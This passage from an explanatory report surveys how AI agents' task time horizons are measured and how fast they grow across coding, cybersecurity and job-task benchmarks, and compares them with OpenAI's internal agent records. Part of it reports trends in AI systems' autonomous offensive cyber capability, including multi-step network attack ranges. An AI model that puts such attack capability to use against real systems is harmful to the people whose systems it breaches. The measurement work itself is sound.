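On SWE-bench Verified, with the assigned times, horizons doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. The difference comes mostly from the weaker models. GPT-4's November 2023 version had a horizon of 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks but 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, the horizons were 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. Over the 13 months between the two models, the horizon grew about 4.6-fold on METR's tasks and 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

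The timed attempts explain much of this. The four tasks that annotators labelled as taking under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while the two longer tasks took about as long as the annotators expected. A model that advances from the shortest band to the one-to-four-hour band gains five doublings on the annotators' times but two on the measured times.

A likely reason is that the contractors had to learn their way around the code first. Half an hour of orientation turns a four-minute fix into a 34-minute one but adds only a quarter to a two-hour task. The growth rate can therefore depend on whose completion times are used. Agents' time horizons started shorter and grew faster when measured against people who know the code.

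The correction is based on six tasks, so it indicates the direction of the error more reliably than its size. Contamination could also have contributed to the fast growth, because the issues and their fixes come from public repositories and later models may have seen more of them in training.

### Inferring task lengths from the models' results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to dispense with human timing on new benchmarks altogether. They used item response theory in its usual form, which infers each task's difficulty from the results. The model gives each AI system an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *b*, along with a number *a* for how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. The log-odds of success are

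*a* × (*θ* − *b*).

Liu and colleagues fitted this to METR's 170 original tasks together with four other benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified
- 38 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, each counted as three tasks: making a valid submission, beating the median entry and winning a medal
- GDPval, a set of professional work from 44 occupations, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge
- the Cybench challenges that at least one model had solved

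On METR's tasks, where human times are known, each extra unit of difficulty went with a 2.26-fold increase in human time, and this relation explained 81% of the variation. Liu and colleagues used it to estimate human times for the other benchmarks' tasks. For example, a task three units harder than a one-hour METR task has an estimated time of 11.5 hours. The resulting horizons doubled about every six months, close to the 196-day doubling time in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

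Liu and colleagues call this independent validation of METR's trend, which is too strong because their time scale comes from METR's tasks. Their conversion also assumes that whatever makes a task hard for models would make it take longer for people. Tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen are a counterexample. On OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks described in Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, people had a median time of 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. BRIDGE would assign these tasks a human time well above two minutes because models often failed them.

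The method works better as a test of whether METR's models progressed similarly on a wider set of tasks. By this test they did, provided METR's relation between difficulty and time holds elsewhere.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most separate estimates of any domain. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months and a six-minute horizon for the best models. Peters presented it as a rough research note and later accepted that the times used as anchors could be a major reason its horizons were so far below METR's. In a follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters also listed as a limitation that each model had only one attempt per task.

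Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, improved the timing by involving ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, offensive cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of roughly three hours with a two-million-token budget. Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite was about four times as long.

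The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a suite of tasks that require them to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. In November 2025, it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* publicised that pace but limited it to "some cyber tasks". By February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

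Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend or a one-off jump. The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons over about the same period, so software and cybersecurity horizons were growing at nearly the same pace before Mythos.

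The size of the jump is much harder to measure. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so the suite is nearly saturated. AISI also has few expert timings for those six tasks. It has timed experts on a little over a third of the whole suite and relies on estimates for the rest.

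AISI can measure these horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. When it removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved its one remaining long task every time, and success rates were too high for AISI to calculate horizons. The limit makes models easier to compare, but AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so a fixed limit probably understates both the horizons and their growth.

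AISI has also built two cyber ranges, simulated company networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. A newer version of Mythos completed one, which requires 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI doesn't calculate horizons from these two tasks, but the results make it less likely that the jump reflects only short, puzzle-like challenges.

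### Text-based work judged by people

Most of these studies score success automatically. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used workers' ratings instead. They started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and kept those for which GPT-4 predicted that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these tasks, they collected 12,078 examples and had five models from a pool of 41 attempt each one. Workers with relevant experience estimated how long each example would take a person and rated each response from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that the response was minimally sufficient and a manager would accept it without edits.

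The best models reached a 60% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. The doubling time was 2.4 months when responses had to match an average worker's and 1.6 months when they had to be better.

These figures look faster than almost anything METR has measured because the success curve is nearly flat. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points at a success rate of 60%. Mertens and colleagues found a drop of 1.08, four times as large, in METR's original data. By the formula above, the same improvement on tasks with METR's steeper curve would give a doubling time four times as long, about 11 months.

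Extending the curve to 50% shows that the horizon means little on these tasks. The best models of mid-2024 would have had a 50% horizon of nearly 50 hours. By the third quarter of 2025 it would have been about 2,000 hours, a full working year, even though the models were told to answer in at most 700 words. The 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes.

Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to report success rates. These rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The gains were about the same for short and long tasks. If the trend continues, the best models would produce minimally sufficient work on 88% to 97% of the tasks by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario, since computing power may not keep growing at its past rate.

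Errors in the workers' time estimates could help explain why the curve is so flat. But to account for the whole difference from METR's data, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which is implausible because METR found that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. METR's very short tasks don't explain the difference either. When Mertens and colleagues removed them from METR's data, the drop in log-odds was still 0.99.

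The form of the test seems to matter more than the field of work. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.29, barely steeper than the average. Mertens and colleagues put all the relevant information in the prompt and asked for a single written answer. METR's agents have to run programs, read the output and correct their own mistakes, so a long task gives them many more opportunities to go wrong.

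### When length says little about difficulty

Mertens and colleagues relate the slope of a success curve to the number of steps that depend on one another. In debugging, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so a longer task is usually harder. Other tasks take people longer only because there is more material to get through. For example, Epoch AI notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read. Similarly, a person may need an hour to watch a long video, but a question about it need not be any harder than one about a five-minute clip.

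In roughly half of the job families that Mertens and colleagues examined, task length made no statistically significant difference to the success rate. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, just under 50%, and longer ones were no harder than shorter ones. A time horizon for legal tasks would be almost meaningless, because a tiny change in the success rate could move it from minutes to years.

For this reason, Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon only where success falls steadily as human time increases. They recommend that anyone who publishes horizons for a new benchmark also plot each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time. On METR's suite, that plot slopes clearly upward except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Without such a plot, a reader can't tell whether a fast doubling time comes from better models or a flat curve.

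### Why horizons differ more than growth rates

| Task source | Source of human times | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Kwa and colleagues) | Annotators' time bands | 51 min (o1) | about 2.3 months |
| METR's tasks and four other benchmarks (Liu and colleagues) | Inferred from models' results, using METR's times | – | about 6 months |
| Five hacking benchmarks (Peters) | Mostly estimates | 6 min (mid-2025) | about 5 months |
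| Offensive cybersecurity (Lyptus Research) | Study with ten security experts | about 3 h (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex) | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 |
| Cybersecurity suite (AISI) | Timings for over a third, estimates for the rest | 16 min at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8 months, later revised to 4.7 |
| Text-based job tasks (Mertens and colleagues) | Workers' estimates | 1.5 h at 60% (mid-2024) | 2.7 months |

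The horizons in the table refer to different models and success rates, so they can't be used to rank domains. But horizons measured at about the same date still differ widely between domains. Peters's mid-2025 horizon of six minutes was about a twentieth of o3's horizon on METR's tasks. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

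Many differences between datasets act roughly as a fixed multiplier on horizons. A tight token budget, unusually fast human experts or a skill that models lack can make horizons ten times shorter in one domain than in another. If that factor stays the same as models improve, the trend line moves down without changing its slope. General improvements in models also tend to raise scores in several technical fields at once.

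If one domain's horizons are shorter than another's by a constant factor, its forecast is later by a fixed time, as with a stricter success threshold. A domain with horizons 20 times shorter is about 22 months behind if horizons double every five months. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, a fourfold gap means a delay of about 11 months. So even with the same growth rate everywhere, month-long projects would become feasible at quite different times in different fields.

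The growth rates in the table still differ by a factor of four. But the two fastest are known to be distorted, one by underestimated times for easy tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the other by a nearly flat curve in the job survey. Lyptus's estimate of 9.8 months covers the period since 2019, so it includes the slower years before reasoning models. Most of the other estimates for the period since 2024 are between four and six months.

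### How independent is the agreement?

These studies use METR's method and test many of the same models, and most of them score answers automatically. SWE-bench Verified runs unit tests, while hacking challenges typically have a hidden string of text, the flag, that a solver has to recover exactly. Reinforcement learning also works best on problems that can be scored automatically. Agreement among these datasets is good evidence that the growth isn't peculiar to METR's task writers or baseliners, but much weaker evidence that it extends to work that nobody can check by running a program.

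The job survey is the best available test of that. Models improved steadily at work judged by people, which is evidence against the idea that progress is limited to tasks that can be scored automatically. But the adjusted doubling time of about 11 months is roughly three times as long as METR's estimates for a similar period. The comparison is rough, since the survey allowed no tools or second attempts, but it suggests we can't assume that the rest of a software project, such as writing specifications or advising a client, will show the same growth as METR's horizons.

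For technical work with a clear test of success, the other datasets support a doubling time of around four to six months, somewhat longer than METR's recent estimates. None of the coding or cybersecurity suites has long enough tasks to show whether that pace continues up to tasks that take a month of work. Only three of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks would take more than four hours, and AISI's longest would take at most a day and a half of work.

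## Do benchmark tasks resemble real engineering?

METR's tasks are tidier than real engineering work, and agents do worse as tasks become more realistic. The forecast depends more on whether agents also improve more slowly on realistic work, which is harder to establish.

### What the tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues name five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones:

- **Automatic scoring.** A program decides whether a solution succeeds, so every task needs an answer that a program can check. This makes tasks less open-ended and leaves less room for judging what would be sensible.
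- **No other agents.** Nobody else acts in the task environment, so an agent never has to coordinate with a colleague or outguess a competitor.
- **Few resource limits.** None of the seconds-long SWAA tasks and few of the HCAST tasks require careful use of something scarce.
- **Few costly mistakes.** A single error rarely ruins an attempt. METR designed the tasks this way partly to save money, because unforgiving tasks would require more paid human attempts.
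- **An unchanging environment.** Nothing changes unless the agent changes it, whereas in a company other people are editing the same code.

The tasks also require little **context**, meaning information that experienced employees use but that most outside experts lack and the task description leaves out. The maintainer of a software package may guess the cause of a bug from earlier ones. They also know whether their employer would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal can shift during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

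Witkin makes the strongest case against the chart, using METR's own list. METR accepts that its messier tasks represent real engineering better, and in Witkin's version of the results, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks. He thinks METR should have made this its headline result. If agents fail more often as tasks become more realistic, and none of the tasks is fully realistic, a horizon of several hours on the suite doesn't show that an agent can do several hours of an engineer's actual job. A month-long project would probably have all the missing features.

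METR also acknowledges in its January note on the limits of the measure that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Nobody selects real work that way, and some of it may remain far beyond any model for many years. A suite without such tasks could show faster progress than an employer would see.

### A fixed delay or a widening gap

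Messiness could affect the forecast in two ways. Under the **constant-factor hypothesis**, every agent's horizon is shorter on real work than on the benchmark by the same ratio, so both horizons double at the same pace. The forecast date then moves later by a fixed amount, as it does with a stricter success threshold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap adds 12 months.

Under the **slower-growth hypothesis**, horizons on real work take longer to double than horizons on benchmark tasks. The gap between them widens with each new generation of models, and the delay is greater for longer projects.

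In an example from Kwa and colleagues, AI reaches a horizon of one work-month in 4.8 years. Starting from half the horizon adds only 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long adds 4.8 years.

Researchers have to measure several generations of models on the same realistic work to distinguish between the hypotheses. Most of the direct tests cover only one model, so they can show a large gap but not whether it is growing.

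Both hypotheses also assume that a horizon exists for real work, which requires agents to fail more often on longer tasks. That may not always be true. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork that paid more than $1 million in total. A job's price should roughly indicate how many hours an engineer would need. Yet METR's note reports that OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and its author doesn't know why. Price may be a poor measure of working time. If it is a good one, then the length of a freelance job does little to predict whether an agent can do it, and no horizon describes the agent's ability at such jobs.

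### METR's messiness score

To test how much these differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 properties they expected to be common in hard real work and difficult for agents. Two contractors and a researcher labeled the tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has, from 0 to 16.

| Kind of difficulty | Properties that add a point |
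|---|---|
| Origin | Comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified; has an unusual constraint that makes it hard |
| Scarcity and mistakes | Uses up a limited resource; is hard to reset; makes an irreversible mistake likely |
| Surroundings | Change by themselves; make causes hard to identify; contain opponents who exploit weaknesses; require real-time coordination |
| Judging success | Not fully automatic; not fully explained; requires meeting the purpose as well as the stated conditions; impossible to check easily along the way |
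| Other demands | Requires seeking out information; modifying the agent's own tools or code; improving the agent's general ability |

An irreversible mistake, meaning one that permanently lowers the achievable score, counts as likely if a relatively weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of the work.

The tasks in the suite had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

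For each additional point of messiness, the average success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success rates that remained after accounting for length.

A rough calculation converts this penalty into time. For an agent whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, losing 8 percentage points of success near the 50% mark has the same effect as making the task about 1.4 times as long (half a doubling). A research paper scores about 6 to 12 points above the suite's average. If each of those points shortened the horizon by that same factor, the agent's horizon on such work would be roughly 7 to 50 times shorter, which delays the forecast by 10 to 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling. This extrapolates the penalty well beyond the range of the data, so it indicates only the scale of the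 delay.

Kwa and colleagues found no sign that agents improve more slowly on messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half, and neither half showed a plateau. This favors the constant-factor hypothesis. The SWE-bench Verified results also cover several generations of models and show no slower growth, but those tasks too are scored automatically.

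However, the result comes from comparing somewhat messy tasks with fairly clean ones, and no task was as messy as a research project. Equal gains in success rate imply equal doubling times only if success rate falls equally steeply with task length in both halves. The models are also old now, and the newest is o3.

Witkin's 30% figure is also dated, and task length affects it too. Messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer, and the suite has very few tasks that are both short and messy. Low success on the messiest half therefore partly reflects length, which the horizon already takes into account. Kwa and colleagues tested messiness more fairly by comparing tasks of similar length.

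But because longer projects tend to be messier, growth could be slower on real work than on the benchmark even if each point of messiness always has the same effect. Suppose each point adds as much difficulty as half a doubling of task length, and real projects gain 0.4 points each time their length doubles. A work-month project would then be about three points messier than a one-hour job. To handle real projects twice as long, an agent would need 1.2 doublings of its benchmark horizon, one for the length and 0.2 for the messiness. A doubling time of 3.6 months on the benchmark would become 4.3 months on real work. Lee similarly argues that complications such as changing goals will matter more as tasks stretch to weeks or months, so the ability we can measure may increasingly diverge from the ability we care about.

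The messiness score could also exaggerate the problem. Kwa and colleagues concede that they chose its properties partly because they expected them to trouble the models of the time, so the penalty may not apply to much older or newer models. Messiness also slows people down, and horizons are measured in human time, so messiness shortens a horizon only if it hurts agents more than the extra human time would suggest.

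In one small experiment, however, a model did better when the task was made messier. The task was to find a fact in a set of local files. Kwa and colleagues replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the relevant report's title from the question. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 often searched for the title exactly as given, failed to find it because the actual title was slightly different, and guessed. Without the title, it searched more widely and found the report more often.

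### METR's own pull requests

Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on five recent issues from an internal METR repository. The issues were real work for METR's staff, and the models couldn't have seen them in training. The researchers split one issue in two because it described separate jobs, making six jobs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each job between 5 and 12 times.

Maintainers graded the results as they would any pull request. A change scored 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor fixes before merging, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small flaws, and 1 if they could merge it as it stood.

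| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.88 (o1) |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 (GPT-4o) |

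Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in under five minutes, but the models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. An agent with o1's horizon of 39 minutes should almost always succeed at a five-minute task, so the maintainers' times were a poor guide to what the models could do. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and their times predicted the models' success reasonably well.

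Contractors often didn't know the tools or methods the project used, whereas the models could use the tools but had difficulty with the wider context of the code.

For a company that wants to replace its own engineers' time, the experiment suggests a gap of 5 to 18 times. If that ratio also held for long projects, it would add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the recent pace. But the evidence comes from four jobs that took maintainers 20 minutes or less. On a month-long project, a newcomer has time to learn the code, so the insider's advantage may shrink. This gap would then narrow as horizons grow, as long as agents can pick up context the way new employees do.

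The experiment also shows why few benchmarks use human graders. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a run, and their grades correlated with one another at 88% to 91%. Contractors took 8 minutes, and their grades correlated at only 50% to 60%. Reliable grading therefore takes up the time of the people who know the code best, and a month-long project would take far longer to review.

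### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with full human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but reviewers judged that none of its solutions could be merged as submitted. Even the code that worked lacked adequate tests or documentation, or didn't follow the project's style.

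METR estimated that a person would need around 26 minutes to bring a solution that passed the tests up to standard, roughly a third of the time the whole task would take. So the agent still saved work when it passed, though the automatic score made its output look more finished than it was. The result covers one model from early 2025 on a handful of tasks and can't show whether the gap between working code and acceptable code has been closing.

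In METR's March 2026 study, which covered more models, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions that AI agents had produced between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work, attributes the rejections to poor code quality and violations of the projects' conventions.

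Reviewers can be stricter in a study than at work, so METR also had them judge the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those. The estimate that maintainers would reject half of the passing AI solutions accounts for this strictness.

The agents had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. METR therefore didn't claim to have found a basic limit on the models' ability. Many faults, such as ignoring a project's conventions, may be easy to fix once someone points them out, and a better prompt might prevent some.

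Over the period studied, the share of solutions that maintainers would merge rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. METR called this only suggestive. A gap in percentage points can widen even if maintainers keep rejecting the same share of working code, so the trend does not by itself establish the slower-growth hypothesis. If maintainers always reject half of the solutions that pass the tests, an agent that passes on 40% of tasks gets 20% merged. A later agent that passes on 80% gets 40% merged, so the gap doubles from 20 points to 40.

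A fixed rejection rate wouldn't fit the constant-factor hypothesis either. If maintainers always rejected half of the working solutions, even an agent that passed every test would get only half its work merged, so it would have no 80% horizon. For messiness to act like a constant factor, maintainers have to accept a larger share of agents' working solutions as agents get better at tasks of a given length. Researchers could check this by comparing rejection rates for older and newer models on short tasks that both usually pass.

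### The trial that found a slowdown

METR's 2025 randomized trial measured whether AI tools make experienced developers faster, not how often an agent succeeds. The 16 participants had worked for years on the open-source projects in the trial. They supplied 246 real issues, such as bugs and new features, and each issue was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Most of those who used AI worked with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

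The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%.

At the time, the best models had horizons of about an hour on METR's suite, and the issues took about two hours on average. The trial shows that a model with a one-hour horizon can be useless, or worse, to an expert working on familiar code, though someone reading the chart might have expected at least a modest benefit. The developers knew their code so well that they were fast without help, much like the maintainers in METR's pull-request experiment. They also had to check and correct what the models wrote, and their projects had high standards. The trial doesn't measure a model's horizon on real work, because a person was always in charge and could choose when to use the model.

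METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up to the trial that found a slowdown. The new data suggest that more recent models speed developers up. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. Some developers declined to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to make that work much faster and didn't want to do it by hand. Many developers also now run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time from starting a task to finishing it is a poor measure of the developer's own effort. METR considers this trial design unreliable for these reasons.

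The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up in about a year is evidence against a plateau on real work. But we can't tell from it whether the horizon on real work is a constant factor below the benchmark horizon or is growing more slowly, because METR measured speed-up, not horizons. METR also abandoned the study design just as the effect became large enough to be informative.

### Work that requires judgment

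Most of these tests involve code that can be at least partly checked automatically. Agents have had particular trouble without such feedback. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, they found that models often couldn't tell whether their solution was right unless they had unit tests or another easy way to check it. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function with as few requests for information as possible. Agents also tended to guess how an unfamiliar programming interface worked and read the documentation only after an error. Half of the 32 failed o1 runs the researchers examined ended because the agent gave up or submitted an answer too early.

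Those observations date from early 2025, but the November 2026 update suggests that the underlying difficulty remains. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require the kind of judgment AI research needs, including designing new AI evaluations. An evaluation's quality is hard to judge quickly because it depends on whether the evaluation measures something important and whether its results hold up.

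METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to a Newsroom America report based on MIT Technology Review's coverage.

The evaluation designs have nevertheless improved. A year earlier METR rated them "clearly below the bar", but it rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design presumably doesn't have to be useful to METR's own researchers to clear the bar, since none was. The ratings show that the models' judgment has improved but not how quickly, because nobody knows how many doublings of a horizon separate the two grades.

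Earlier work by METR suggests a related weakness on open-ended problems with large budgets. According to The Decoder, agents often solved simple tasks with small budgets faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks became harder. The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun estimated that about 70% of the ideas from AI agents could in principle go into the project, though he found many of them unoriginal. This result is much better than the one for evaluation design, perhaps because an agent in the speedrun can time its own program to find out whether an idea worked.

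This difference in feedback is the best argument for the slower-growth hypothesis. Developers can't use reinforcement learning as easily when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. If reinforcement learning, which steepened the trend in 2024, works less well on judgment, horizons should grow more slowly for work that depends on judgment than for work that is easy to check. A month-long project usually includes both kinds of work, so slower progress on judgment could delay automation of the whole project.

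How much the training transfers is still unclear. An agent that has learned to plan, test its ideas and recover from mistakes while writing code may use the same skills to design an evaluation. The improvement in METR's ratings is consistent with such transfer. So is the steady progress that Mertens and colleagues found on written work judged by people, although that progress was slower than METR's trend after adjusting for the flat success curve.

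Data from AI companies might help, because they cover real assignments over several months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Naam infers from such records that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. METR's own tests provide better evidence for a constant factor than for slower growth, but that evidence comes almost entirely from software tasks with fairly clear goals. METR's Matt Putz expects that any trend in work that depends on judgment will remain hard to establish.

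## What do records of agents at work inside companies show?

OpenAI has tracked how often its researchers' coding agents succeed at real requests. Few other tests of realistic work have followed success rates across several generations of models, as this one has. In October 2026, the agents completed nearly half of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was a little over two hours. On METR's suite, GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a work week. It isn't clear from the records whether this gap is growing.

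### How OpenAI counted successes

In September 2026, OpenAI described a study of requests its staff had made to AI agents, rather than tasks written for a benchmark. It used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts records of work, to judge whether the requests had succeeded, and grouped them by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI excluded requests whose outcome was uncertain and left out of its chart any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counted anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

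That series ran from January to July. OpenAI published a longer study on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the study used an updated methodology, so its figures can't simply be joined to the earlier ones. The new figures count only work that agents finished without human intervention.

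| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. The next table covers August to mid-October and includes both broad categories and narrower types of task. The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and those for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

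| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Doubling the length of a job lowered the success rate in October by 11 percentage points, while success rates for the best and worst kinds of work differ by 54 points. If those two kinds of job were equally long, that difference would equal the effect of roughly four to five doublings in length. The time a person spends on monitoring is also a poor measure of its difficulty, because they may spend hours watching a training run in which nothing goes wrong.

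### From success rates to a horizon

The middle of the two-to-four-hour band, on a logarithmic scale, is about 2 hours 50 minutes. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time on tasks of that length must have a 50% horizon slightly shorter than that. A straight line through the log-odds of the two October figures crosses 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes.

GPT-6 Astra has a 40-hour horizon on METR's suite. On a success curve whose 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 91% of the jobs in the shorter band and 84% of those in the longer one. The recorded rates were about half as high or less. The real gap may be larger, because OpenAI's researchers could also use unreleased models.

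The 50% horizon in March, calculated the same way, was 51 minutes. The longest horizon on METR's chart at about that time was 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark horizon was therefore about 14 times the workplace horizon in March and 18 times in October.

In September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition without completing such tasks reliably. The following month, OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour jobs unaided.

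### Naam's critique

Naam makes the most forceful use of these records in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculating that agents reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment to account for ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers and for broken tools.

Naam estimates 80% benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch's capability index. These are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. He estimates that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

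More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening. A fixed gap, even a hundredfold one, would delay the forecast date by only about seven doubling times. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If that continues, the slower-growth hypothesis is right.

Only the OpenAI data can support this claim. Google DeepMind's chart, released with its Gemini 4 Argon model, covers a single period. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, and that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. This agrees with Naam's view of the present but is not evidence for or against a trend.

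Agents with short horizons can still be useful. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Researchers can run many agents at once and discard what fails, so the poll is compatible with Naam's figures.

### How much of the gap comes from the measurement?

Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations, but Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon has been measured at about four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. These gaps are large, and the ratios are probably too low because newer models would presumably do better than Mythos.

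Much more of the gap could come from differences in whose time defines a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the code. OpenAI estimates the time "a human" would need, and if that means one of its own engineers, the same task would count as shorter. In METR's pull-request experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and a factor of 18 would explain the whole gap at 50%. Naam allows for a tenfold difference between generalists and experts, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained at 80%.

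Estimated task times are also imprecise, whether they come from METR's experts or from language models. Epoch AI asked three models to estimate the human hours behind 7,524 pull requests. Each model read the title, the description, the number of lines changed and a sample of the code, and Epoch took the median of the three estimates. The median reduces the effect of one model's odd estimate but doesn't correct a bias that all three share.

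A constant error in OpenAI's estimates would change the size of the gap but not its growth. Random errors flatten the success curve and lower the 80% horizon most, so they distort Naam's comparison, which uses that horizon, more than they would distort one that used the 50% horizon.

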